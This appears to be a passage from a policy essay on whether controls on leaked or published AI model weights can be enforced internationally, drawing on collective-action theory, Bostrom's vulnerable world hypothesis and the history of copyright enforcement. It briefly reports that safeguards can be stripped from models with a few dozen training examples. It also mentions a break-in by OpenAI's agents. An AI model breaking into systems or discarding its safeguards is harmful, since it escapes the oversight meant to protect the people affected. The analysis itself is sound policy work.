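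| Laboratory materials and practice | Biological and chemical weapons | Anything done entirely on a computer |
| Access to the target | Attacks on isolated military or industrial systems | Fraud by email, or attacks on neglected machines connected to the internet |

Chips are the easiest of these inputs for governments to monitor, because they are physical and few firms make the most advanced ones. They are also unevenly spread. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, whose count Gomes cites, found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI models usually run on. But a holder elsewhere can rent those chips over the internet unless the cloud company refuses. Criminals can also steal computing time, as the Fireworks intruders did by running their own work on the company's machines, though the victim may notice the higher bill or the slowdown.

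A company that wants to sell access to a stolen model needs more computing power than other holders of the weights. Its customers also have to be able to find it, which means the developer's lawyers can find it too. Commercial theft is therefore easier to contain than misuse by a holder with no reason to advertise.

The need for technical skill is a weak barrier to obtaining a model without safeguards. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples and several minutes can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. Once someone uploads the altered weights, others can download them without needing that skill.

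Computing power is rarely the obstacle for someone seeking to build a biological weapon, who may need only a few hundred answers from a model. The developer of a closed model has a chance to notice the questions. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts in 2026 after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. No developer can monitor a downloaded copy this way, but the attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and carry out difficult work by hand. How much protection these obstacles give depends on how far a model's advice can replace laboratory experience, which is hard to measure.

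Cyberattacks do not require a laboratory, and a model that can plan and write an attack supplies much of the skill. With more computing power, an attacker can try more targets. But defenders can use the same weights. CBS News describes how Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack. A leak of a model that can carry out cyberattacks therefore helps both sides, though defenders lose their head start.

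Falling costs make computing power less of a barrier. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford University figures that Gomes cites. Developers have also made smaller models more capable, so a task that once needed a server may later need only a laptop. These changes do not make laboratory materials easier to obtain.

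A developer could in principle build a model that runs only on particular chips, so that a thief would need the right hardware as well as the file. Barnett and colleagues list this among the ways to limit the spread of models but rate its technical readiness as low, meaning that it lacks working prototypes. For current weights, the barrier is the size of the computer needed to run them. If a dangerous model fits on a laptop, controlling its use through hardware would mean monitoring personal computers. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt personal computers from a global monitoring scheme but accept that this may not be possible once sufficiently advanced models have spread.

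## The argument that larger groups must enforce

A control on model weights can fail because one person in one country puts a copy online and the authorities there leave it alone. It seems to follow that the control has to reach nearly every country. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Keeping others from using a good takes enforcement, and somebody has to pay for it.
2. Anyone who has a copyable file can duplicate it cheaply and host the copy in any country.
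3. One haven, a jurisdiction that does not enforce a control which others enforce, can therefore supply everyone.
4. No single state can police all possible havens at an acceptable cost.
5. So enforcement must cover nearly all the states able to host or use the file.

The conclusion concerns only what a control needs to work. Worldwide enforcement could still do more harm than good. The conclusion also does not specify who does the enforcing, since a country may apply the rule itself or a stronger country may force it to.

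### How one enforcer comes to cover a territory

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick explained how people without a government might end up with a single system of enforcement. At first, neighbours promise to answer one another's calls for help. This works badly, because everyone is always on call and a paranoid member can summon the rest over nothing. So people hire professional agencies.

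Sooner or later, clients of two protection agencies quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is right. They may fight, and if one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own base, clients move or change agency until each agency has its own territory. If the agencies are evenly matched, they may tire of fighting and set up a court whose rulings both accept. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a common system, because a second-best protector, unlike a second-best car, is of little use against clients of the best one.

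Nozick's agencies end up with separate territories when their power fades with distance, but access to a file does not fade that way. If his reasoning extends to files, easy copying brings people who live far apart into frequent disputes, like those that led his evenly matched agencies to agree on a court. But those agencies agreed because the fighting hurt both of them. A state that sells copies of other countries' models, and has none of its own to lose, lacks that reason to agree.

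Nozick also considered an outlaw agency that robs outsiders. Other agencies could unite against it, or people could refuse to deal with its clients. He thought a boycott would work only under very optimistic assumptions about how little clients could hide and how little they would lose by leaving. The outlaw's weakness is that nobody obeys it willingly. A haven need not have this weakness, since it may be an ordinary state whose citizens pay their taxes, and it can describe its policy as free trade or open science.

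### Why a shared interest is not enough

States may not all adopt a control, even if it would make every one of them safer. Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a shared benefit, even if all of them want it, unless someone forces them or offers each a separate reward.

Suppose twenty states are considering a control, and each state that joins gives up 2 units and adds 0.5 to the benefit that every state receives. If all twenty join, each receives 10, for a net gain of 8. But a state that drops out saves 2 and loses only 0.5, so it does better by dropping out whatever the others do. As a result, nobody joins and nobody receives anything. Enjoying a benefit without contributing to it is called free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the structure as a prisoner's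 dilemma with many players, in which each player's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation*, points out that states have particular difficulty with such problems because they have no authority above them, and without one the best outcome for all may not last.

Olson made an exception for groups in which one member has a great deal at stake. Let V be the value of the benefit to the whole group, C its total cost and F the fraction of V that goes to one member. That member gains by paying for everything if

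F × V > C.

If a control costs $20 billion a year and prevents $100 billion of damage, a state that would have suffered a quarter of the damage saves $25 billion, so it would pay the full cost alone if it had to. A state that would have suffered a hundredth of the damage saves $1 billion and can leave the larger state to pay. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it helped explain why large countries paid so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

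### Weakest links and best shots

In Olson's problem the contributions add up, so one missing contribution makes little difference. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that other shared benefits depend on the smallest contribution or the largest. If each family on a low-lying island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. The wall is a weakest-link good. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, the best one they find may serve everybody, which makes the vaccine a best-shot good. With contributions x₁ to xₙ, the amount available to everyone is

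- x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ when contributions add up,
- min(x₁, …, xₙ) for a weakest-link good,
- max(x₁, …, xₙ) for a best-shot good.

Keeping weights from spreading is close to a weakest-link good, because the most careless or unwilling state sets the level of protection. For someone who wants everybody to have the model, publication is a best-shot good, because one successful upload is enough.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) treats weakest-link problems separately from mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. Controls on model weights involve both. Smallpox eradication, completed in 1980, was a weakest-link problem because every country had to eliminate the disease, and some could not do so without help. *Smallpox and Global Governance* reports that international donors paid $98 million and the countries where the disease was endemic paid $200 million. The United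 States, the largest donor, recovers its contribution every 26 days through savings on vaccination and health care. Even these sums were hard to raise. Smallpox was easier to control than weights in one respect, because no country had a financial interest in exporting it.

A weakest-link rule discourages free riding because a family that neglects its part of the sea wall floods its own house along with everyone else's. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players contribute one after another under all three rules. As the theory predicts, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. However, none of these rules includes a payment for failing to contribute, whereas a haven may expect to be paid for failing to enforce controls.

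### Twenty states and one haven

If protection in the earlier example depends instead on the weakest link, each of the twenty states gains 10 when all of them enforce and nothing when even one does not. Enforcement still costs each state 2. The table shows what one state receives after costs.

| What the other 19 states do | The state enforces | The state does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| All of them enforce | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 |
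| At least one does not | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |

Full enforcement is stable because a state that stops while all the others enforce loses 8. No enforcement is also stable, since a state that starts alone loses 2. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium because no state gains by changing course on its own. Full enforcement is worth 160 to the group and no enforcement is worth 0, but a group that starts without enforcement can stay that way.

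A state's decision to enforce depends on what it expects the others to do. If it thinks the other 19 will all enforce with probability p, it expects to gain 10p and lose 2, so it enforces if p is above 20%. If each of the 19 independently enforces with probability q, the chance that all do is q^19, which exceeds 20% only if q is above about 92%. With 100 states, q would have to be above 98%. The same multiplication makes a leak likely when many holders have a file. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, by Barbieri and Malueg, studies a weakest-link game in which each player knows only its own costs. It finds several equilibria even when the players start out alike, and even the best one is inefficient.

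Disease campaigns face the same problem. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes a case in which either every country eliminates a disease or none does, and each needs assurance that the others will follow through. One remedy is for states to commit publicly, one at a time. Once 19 states have joined, the twentieth gets 8 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. The nineteenth can foresee this, and so can every state before it, so the first can safely begin. The sequence works only if a state that has joined cannot stop enforcing without the others noticing. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), which models leadership among states, also finds that suitable institutions increase cooperation over goods close to the weakest-link type.

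Now suppose that one of the twenty could earn 15 as a haven by hosting and selling access to files that the others restrict. It would receive 15 for refusing and 8 for enforcing. Even if it trusted the others to enforce, it would need a transfer of at least 7 to have a reason to join. The other 19 can afford this, since full enforcement gives them a joint surplus of 19 × 8 = 152. Split equally, a payment of 7 would cost each of them about 0.37.

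The haven could in principle ask for almost the whole 152 rather than settle for 7, because the others get nothing without it. Olson saw the same problem in price-fixing cartels, where one firm that refuses to join can ruin the scheme, and he compared it to voting under a rule of unanimity. A single holdout can then demand most of the group's gain, which gives every other member a reason to try holding out too.

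With several potential havens, the minimum payments themselves become a strain. If k states each need 7 and the other 20 − k have 8 apiece, the money suffices as long as

7k ≤ 8(20 − k).

Ten havens need 70, which the other ten states can cover from their surplus of 80. Eleven havens need 77, but the remaining nine states have only 72. Bargaining can wreck the agreement even when far fewer states hold out. If just two states each demand 75, the total is 150, and the other 18 states have only 144.

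The states that pay also face Olson's problem among themselves, since each would prefer the others to fund the transfer. Paying havens may create more of them, because a government can threaten to become one just to collect the money. A penalty doesn't create that incentive. If the other states can impose a loss of more than 7 on a haven that refuses, such as by restricting its trade, the haven does better by enforcing. The threat works only if the haven expects them to carry it out, but restricting trade also hurts their own exporters.

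### When one lapse is a catastrophe

The example assumes that a single haven destroys the whole benefit. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom described technologies for which this would be nearly true. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the glass, and if one country had kept the method secret, physicists elsewhere would have discovered it.

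Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting within their borders, no institution reliably settles the most serious problems between states, and motives vary so much that a few people would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly hurt them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting more than a decade.

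Bostrom applies this argument to a biological technology that would let one person start a pandemic killing billions. If it existed, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the means to stop its citizens from using it, however well governed that state was otherwise. He compares even a state that refuses to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

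Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But Bostrom estimates that halving their number might reduce the danger by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether causing a catastrophe with a future technology would take thousands of such people or just one.

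The case for covering every state depends on the worst thing a holder of copied model weights could do with them. A model that helps fraudsters write better emails is far below Bostrom's threshold, and most countries could tolerate a haven for it.

### Norms without police

Even if exclusion needs enforcement, the enforcer need not be a state. In a 1991 book, Robert Ellickson reported that neighbours in Shasta County, California, mostly settled disputes over stray cattle by their own norms and paid little attention to the law. A rancher who let his animals wander could expect gossip first, then threats, and eventually harm to the animals.

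Ostrom recalls that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Her own research on shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems documented many groups whose members did contribute. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, members who watched one another, and punishments that started small and grew with repeated offences.

Exclusion took the ranchers time and caused bad feeling, though it required no taxes. But their example shows that a group can enforce a rule without a police force if its members know one another and can see who breaks it. The few companies able to train the most capable models nearly meet these conditions. A company that published something its peers thought reckless could lose partners and recruits.

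Social norms are less likely to restrain people who download weights. The forum user who posted the link to Llama was anonymous, so his neighbours could not shun him for it. Many programmers also regard publishing a model as generous, so a norm may work against the control. Norms can therefore help to delay a first release, but they are a poor way to stop a file from circulating.

### Before and after the first leak

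A file can spread anywhere only after someone outside the trusted group has a copy. While a developer and its approved hosts hold the only copies of a model's weights, a state that hosts none of them cannot become a haven for that model, however lax its laws. Until a copy leaks, controls have to reach only the countries where the copies are kept and those whose spies or criminals might steal one, which could be a short list.

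Before model weights leak, a handful of governments, those of the countries hosting the weights, could enforce a control on them. After a leak, copies could be kept in any country with storage and an internet connection, so the control needs almost every government. The number of states required depends on whether the weights have leaked as well as on the technology. A developer that approves hosts in new countries increases the number of governments needed before a leak and also makes a leak more likely.

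Openly releasing a model file skips the first stage for that file. The short list then consists of the countries able to produce such models, because their governments can still act before publication. A treaty among a few producing countries might therefore prevent releases for years and then become nearly useless after a single leak.

### Reaching the haven and using what it sells

Even after a leak, a haven can supply everyone only if customers elsewhere can reach it. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that governments often control foreign websites through companies at home. A government that cannot arrest the owner of an offshore website can pressure the internet providers, search engines, banks and payment companies that connect him with his customers. In 2002, for example, Citibank agreed with New York's attorney general to block the use of its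 credit cards for online gambling, which did not require the casinos' home governments to cooperate.

HavenCo, a business built explicitly as a data haven, also struggled. It opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast whose occupants claimed independence, and offered to host data beyond the reach of most national laws. It attracted few customers and went offline in 2008. A firm that stored its records there still had staff, bank accounts and buyers in countries whose courts could reach them.

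AI has many possible points of control. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) identify them along the industry's supply chain, which includes chip manufacturers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, businesses that deploy applications, supporting platforms, and end users. They warn that decentralising the industry may make enforcement harder. It is much easier to apply a law to three cloud companies than to everyone who owns a graphics card.

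However, intermediaries have less power over a file than over a casino. A gambler has to send money repeatedly, and a bank can refuse any of the payments, whereas someone who wants the weights only has to download them once. Blocking payments and websites therefore works best against a haven that sells access to a model running on its own machines, and badly against one that gives the file away, particularly over BitTorrent.

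The number of states that must enforce also depends on where intermediaries are based. If the main cloud, search and payment companies are in a few countries, those countries can do much of the enforcement, and fewer other states are needed. But another state can build its own companies to serve anyone the first group has cut off.

For a haven to pose a threat, its customers must also be able to use what it supplies. Bostrom considers restricting materials and equipment a good way to deal with some dangers, but not when the ingredients are already everywhere. He suggests that a few closely monitored providers could synthesize DNA as a service instead of selling the machines. Something similar may work for models so large that most users have to rent chips to run them. If the rental companies check what their customers run, a haven that has only the model file is less of a threat.

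In the twenty-state example, suppose chips are scarce, so one haven reduces each state's gain from 10 to 6 instead of to 0. The 19 enforcing states still keep 4 each after enforcement costs, so they have reason to continue without the haven. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) studies such intermediate cases, in which a low contribution does extra damage but does not determine the outcome alone. In its model, a "weaker-link" good has a single equilibrium, so states would not get stuck in the worse of two.

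The haven becomes less important but harder to buy out. If it still earns 15, it also gets 6 from the others' enforcement, for a total of 21. It would need a transfer of 13 to accept 8 instead. The others would gain 4 each, or 76 together, if it joined, so a bargain is still possible.

Free riding returns as the damage from one lapse shrinks. If one state's failure to enforce lowered everyone's gain only from 10 to 9, each state would gain by lapsing, since it would save 2 and lose 1, even if it earned nothing as a haven. Scarce chips thus ease the holdout problem but may bring back the free riding that Olson described.

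### One state acting alone

The fourth premise, that no single state can police every haven at an acceptable cost, is an estimate and could be wrong for a sufficiently powerful state, as Olson's exception shows. Suppose one of the twenty states is much larger than the others and gains 60 from full enforcement. If making each of the other 19 comply costs it 2, and its own enforcement costs another 2, the total is 40, so it would act even if no other state contributed. If compliance costs it 4 per state, the total is 78 and it would not act alone. Bostrom accepts that one dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency, for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation.

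Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a similar historical case. Brazil had banned the import of slaves in 1831 but let it continue. In 1850 the Royal Navy entered Brazilian waters and harbours to seize slave ships, and that year Brazil passed a new law and began to enforce it. Even with the strongest navy in the world, Britain needed about six decades to help end the trade, and ships full of people are much easier to find than a digital file.

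A powerful state would probably have to pressure the government of a country that harbors copies instead of hunting for the copies. Pressure may work against a small country that depends on trade, but it is much less likely to work against a nuclear power or a country that makes its own chips. The powerful state may also keep for itself the models that it denies to others, which would give other countries less reason to help.

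The argument moves too quickly from the failure of one state to the need for nearly all. Three or four large states might together manage enforcement that would not be worthwhile for any of them alone. In the example with a cost of 78, a second large state that also gained 60 would make joint action worthwhile. The two would gain 120 together, and their combined cost would be no higher than 78 because the second state complies voluntarily. The premises show that enforcement must reach nearly every relevant country, but not that nearly every country must join in willingly.

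### Who restrains the enforcer

A body able to enforce a control everywhere could use the same powers for other purposes. An inspector with access to every large data centre could pass trade secrets to a favoured company. A council that decides which models are too dangerous could unfairly rule against its rivals' models. Bostrom lists wider dangers, including that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a harmful ideology could take hold in a world government. If such a government failed, the whole world would suffer, and there would be no country outside it where people could try a different system.

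The twenty-state example can include this risk. Full enforcement leaves each state 8 better off than no enforcement. Suppose the enforcing body has a probability a of abusing its power in a given year, and that abuse would leave each state 100 worse off. The expected loss is 100a, so enforcement is worth having only if a is below 8%. States might reasonably accept a higher risk if uncontrolled weights threatened a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 to each state, but they should accept hardly any if copying a model would only reduce its developer's income.

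Bostrom replies that the body's task could be kept narrow. It would need to suppress only activities that a very large majority strongly opposes, or to settle only those disputes between states that could end in devastation. It would not need authority over taxes or speech. But its equipment could do more than its mandate allows, since software that searches personal computers for a forbidden model can also search them for a forbidden pamphlet.

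Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to create such a body if they waited until the danger was obvious, since negotiations can take decades and one country may change its mind while another is still deciding. The superpowers recognised the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still achieved only limited disarmament.

States could divide the power instead. In Nozick's account, evenly matched agencies share a court while keeping their own forces. An agreement on model weights could likewise have common rules and judges but leave searches and arrests to national police. Anyone who captured the court would control much less, but a government that wanted to run a haven could tell its police not to act.

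## International copyright as a test of wide enforcement

In 1886, ten mostly European states signed the Berne Convention, agreeing to protect one another's authors. Nearly every trading country has since promised to protect foreign books, songs, films and software. Copyright is therefore the longest-running test of shared enforcement over goods that anyone can copy, and economists have measured some of its effects.

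The early international copyright system relied largely on goodwill. Scotchmer (2002), in *The Political Economy of Intellectual Property Treaties*, notes that the Berne Convention did not provide for enforcement. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that now administers it, has only weak powers. A government that ignored the piracy of foreign works could expect little more than complaints.

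### A promise backed by trade

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 1994) tied copyright to trade. A country must accept TRIPS to get the market access that WTO membership brings.

TRIPS sets minimum standards, which members may exceed. Members must follow most of the Berne Convention, protect computer programs as literary works and give sound recordings at least 50 years of protection. They must also treat other members' nationals at least as well as their own, with a few exceptions.

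UNCTAD's *Enforcement* (2004), a commentary by the United Nations trade and development body, points out that such rights are worth little to an owner without effective procedures for enforcing them. TRIPS therefore lists powers that courts and customs officers must have. A judge must be able to order an infringer to stop and pay damages, and to act before hearing the other side if someone might destroy evidence. Owners must be able to ask customs to hold suspected pirated goods. Member countries must also make wilful copyright piracy on a commercial scale a crime.

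These duties mostly concern what officials have the power to do, so a government can meet them while doing little enforcement. Members choose how to carry out the agreement within their own legal systems, and South Centre's *TRIPS Flexibilities relating to Enforcement* (2021) stresses that this freedom extends to the enforcement duties. TRIPS also lets members decide how to divide money and staff between intellectual property and other law enforcement, so a country with a sound copyright statute and working courts may be in full compliance even if it has only two piracy investigators.

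China brought criminal cases for piracy only above certain thresholds, such as 500 illegal copies. The United States challenged these thresholds at the WTO, but in 2009 a panel found that it had not shown them to be too high for piracy "on a commercial scale". The panel ruled against China on other points.

Only governments can bring such complaints. If a panel finds a violation and the losing country doesn't correct it within a reasonable time, the winner can ask for permission to withdraw trade benefits worth about as much as its loss. The WTO has no police and collects no fines, so the force of the threat depends on which country makes it. In 2000 a panel ruled against an American law that lets many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The United States kept the law and paid European rights holders $3.3 million to cover three years.

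Antigua won a World Trade Organization case over American restrictions on online gambling. Retaliating with higher tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt its own consumers, so in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year of its obligations on American intellectual property instead. This in effect permitted a small country to become a limited haven for copying. Antigua received formal authorization in 2013 and appears never to have used it.

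The threat has weakened further since December 2019, when the WTO's appeal body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases. A losing country can now stall a ruling by appealing it. The European Union, China and some other members agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators. In July 2025 those arbitrators ruled on Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. They held that a member must not frustrate other members' protection of intellectual property in their own territories. That rule probably does not apply to a country that merely fails to enforce intellectual property rights.

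TRIPS already gives developers of closed models some protection. Members must protect trade secrets under much the same conditions as American law, so a developer whose weights were stolen should have some legal remedy in most trading countries. But TRIPS does not require members to make the theft of trade secrets a crime, and it covers a person who receives stolen information only if they knew about the theft or were grossly negligent in not knowing.

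### Why exporters want stronger rules

A country that imports most of its films and software has little to gain from making its own citizens pay for them. Scotchmer's model shows how countries' interests differ. Suppose two countries of equal size enjoy ten works, nine made in the first country and one in the second. If a work is free, consumers in each country get 100 units of benefit from it. If a country enforces the owner's exclusive right, its consumers keep 25, the owner earns 50 there, and 25 is lost because some people go without. The proportions match the earlier example of a model that half its potential users paid for. Suppose all ten works would be made with or without enforcement, so production costs can be left out.

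| Who enforces | Exporting country receives | Importing country receives |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter only | 700 | 1,050 |
| Both | 1,150 | 350 |

The exporter gains 450 when the importer starts to enforce, but the importer loses 700. The difference of 250 is the benefit lost by people in the importing country who now go without. The exporter could not use its gains to buy the importer's agreement, because it would have to pay more than it receives.

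The result changes if owners need income from the second market to cover their costs. If each work costs 75 to make and earns its owner 50 in each country that enforces copyright, the owner will make it only if both countries enforce. Without the importer's enforcement, there are no works unless someone pays for them in another way. With enforcement, the exporter receives 475 and the importer 275 after costs. Both countries therefore want the treaty, although either may still fail to act if it expects the other not to.

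Scotchmer also gives a condition for a country to protect foreigners without getting anything in return. If m is the fraction of a work's benefit that consumers keep when they have to pay the owner's price, protection helps them only if it multiplies the number of foreign works by more than

1 / m.

In the example, m is one quarter, so foreigners would have to produce more than four times as many works. A small country's market is very unlikely to have that effect. Small countries may still join if joining is the only way to get their authors protection in large foreign markets.

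A country's support for strong rules seems to depend on both the size of its market and how much protected work it produces. Scotchmer finds that if two countries are equally inventive, the one with the smaller market prefers broader protection, since it pays less to foreigners than it earns from them. Large economies such as the United States nonetheless wanted more protection in the TRIPS negotiations, which suggests that their greater output of protected works mattered more than the size of their markets.

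Grossman and Lai (2004), in *International Protection of Intellectual Property*, reach a related conclusion about patents, that identical rules across countries are neither necessary nor sufficient for the best worldwide result. Their model has two countries, North and South, which differ in market size and capacity for innovation. When each chooses its own policy, the North has reasons to protect inventions more strongly. The South can lose when it raises its protection to a common level.

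American policy changed with the country's position in this trade. The United States stayed out of the Berne Convention for a century, partly because the convention's rules conflicted with its own, and joined in 1989 after becoming a major exporter of copyrighted works. It then led the campaign for TRIPS. Scotchmer cites an estimate that the agreement's patent rules would have raised revenue from American patents issued in 1988 alone by $4.5 billion.

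Importers accepted TRIPS because they got other benefits in return. Scotchmer writes that linking the negotiations to tariff cuts allowed small countries to be "strong-armed" into treaties that did not otherwise serve them. This kind of bargain can succeed where the cash payment in the example fails, because lower tariffs can create additional gains. Developing countries also got until 2000 to apply most of the rules, and the WTO has repeatedly extended the deadline for the least developed countries, most recently to 2034. Rich members also promised poorer countries legal and technical help.

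A treaty protecting AI developers' revenue would divide countries in a similar way. States without large developers would be importers, and the developers' home states would have to offer them something in return for joining. In one respect, it is easier to persuade countries to join a treaty against the spread of dangerous models, since even a country with no AI industry has hospitals and banks that criminals might use those models to attack.

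### Locks and the tools that break them

By the mid-1990s copyright owners expected people to copy files at home, where customs officers would not find the copies. They wanted to put technical locks on the files and have the law protect the locks. WIPO's two internet treaties of 1996, one for authors and one for performers and record producers, require members to provide effective legal remedies against people who break such locks. The United States implemented this rule in 1998 and also banned trade in tools made to break the locks.

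DVD encryption tested this approach almost immediately. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, helped publish DeCSS, a program that unlocked the discs. American courts ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting the program or linking to it. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen, who had been playing films he had bought, and Norway did not yet have a law implementing the WIPO rule. By then the program was on websites in many countries. Enforcing the ban on breaking locks meant controlling the program as well as the films, and anyone could copy the program too.

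A lock also stops no one once a single person posts an unlocked copy, because others can download it without any special tool. But locks discourage people who would copy a film only if it took no effort, and that is enough for a streaming service to sell to most of its customers.

Eckersley (2011), in *Digital Copyright & The Alternatives*, calls the resulting system, in which exclusive rights and piracy are both economically significant, "weak copyright". He uses "strong copyright" for a system in which locks and other enforcement make piracy economically unimportant. He argues that harmonizing copyright across countries was a mistake, because treaties prevented governments from trying different responses to the new technology, such as paying artists from public funds according to how often people download their work.

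### What enforcement did to piracy

Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, according to figures cited in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020). Piracy was probably not the only cause, since people could also buy single tracks instead of whole albums. But most of the studies the paper reviews find that piracy reduces sales, so there were lost sales for enforcement to recover.

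Sweden tried to deter downloaders with a law that let copyright owners obtain the identities of people suspected of sharing files. The law took effect on 1 April 2009. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared changes in internet traffic and music sales in Sweden with those in Norway and Finland over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that happened in all three countries. Over the first six months, the law reduced Swedish internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36%. After that, the effects almost disappeared.

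The two economists suspected weak enforcement. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) reports that courts convicted only a handful of file-sharers in the first few years, while hundreds of thousands of people took steps to avoid the law. Only the rise in digital music sales lasted. People apparently reacted to the threat of punishment, then learned that it was rarely carried out.

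These figures are subject to some caveats. A Stockholm court convicted the men behind The Pirate Bay, a Swedish piracy site, in the same month, and the comparison with Norway and Finland cannot fully separate the effect of the convictions from that of the law. Traffic began to fall on the day the law took effect, which suggests that the law caused the initial drop. The recovery is harder to interpret. The Local reported that a spokesman for Sweden's Anti-Pirate Bureau thought legal services and streamed television might explain why traffic came back, in which case traffic understates how long piracy stayed down. Effects also differed between products. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), an earlier version of the study, found no significant change in sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

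Closing websites had mixed results. In June 2011 the authorities shut down kino.to, a popular German site that linked to pirated films stored elsewhere. *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) followed the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three comparison countries. The closure did little to reduce piracy or increase legal viewing, mainly because users soon found other pirate sites. The working paper *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, by Aguiar and colleagues, reported a significant but short-lived fall in piracy. New sites appeared quickly and left the market divided among more sites, which could make the next closure less effective.

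The closure of Megaupload in January 2012 had a larger effect. Megaupload stored the files itself, more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. Danaher and Smith compared countries where many people had used it with countries where few had. According to TorrentFreak, they found that the closure raised two Hollywood studios' digital film revenue by 6% to 10% over roughly the next four months. The closure also took cooperation between countries, since American prosecutors brought the case and New Zealand police arrested the founder, Kim Dotcom. New Zealand's justice minister did not sign his extradition order until August 2024.

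Danaher and colleagues think the two closures differed because removing stored files breaks every link to them, while a page of links is easy to replace. Another study they review supports this explanation. Legal sales rose when a private company searched for pirated e-books and made websites remove them.

British courts ordered the six main internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, to stop connecting their customers to listed sites. The sites stayed open, but blocking them required no help from foreign governments, and by 2016 more than 25 countries had tried the method. Users could still switch to an unblocked site, use a copy of a blocked one, or subscribe to a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

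In May 2012 British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, which then reportedly had 3.7 million users in the country. They blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. Everyone in Britain lost access at about the same time, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so Danaher and colleagues compared people by how much they had used the blocked sites. If blocking worked, the heaviest users should have changed their behaviour most.

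Blocking The Pirate Bay did not increase legal viewing. Its users went to other pirate sites and VPNs. After each of the larger blocks, the affected users pirated less and used paid streaming services 7% to 12% more. The researchers attribute this mainly to the time and effort needed to find and learn to use another pirate site. A user probably knows an alternative to one blocked site, but when 19 are blocked, may have to search among unfamiliar sites that could infect a computer with malware.

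The blocks differed in date as well as number, which complicates the comparison. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, only four months before the block on The Pirate Bay. People who lost access to a pirate site in 2014 had better legal services to turn to than in 2012, which may explain part of the difference. The film industry also had a financial interest in the findings. In the 2018 version of the study, Danaher and colleagues disclosed that their research centre received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, though they worked without the association's oversight. Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that studios that supply data cannot prevent him from publishing the results.

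These findings can be read as a case for broad and sustained enforcement. The Swedish effect faded when few convictions followed, and British users changed their habits when they lost many sites at once. *The Decline of Online Piracy* (Quintais and Poort, 2019) argues instead that markets, rather than enforcement, reduced piracy. In this view, people stopped pirating music largely because a cheap subscription became more convenient than searching for free files. The lasting rise in Swedish digital sales fits this explanation at least as well as it fits fear of the law.

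The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett defends strong intellectual property rights in a 2025 essay for the Cato Institute, but he attributes the recovery in music to both enforcement and legal streaming services. He argues that these services restored the ability to exclude people who don't pay, through a mixture of law, technology and contract. It is hard to say how much each part contributed, because cheap legal services give users of closed pirate sites an alternative, while court orders reduce the free competition those services face. None of the studies examines one without the other, so they cannot settle how far piracy would have fallen without enforcement.

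### Why a song can leak and a dangerous model cannot

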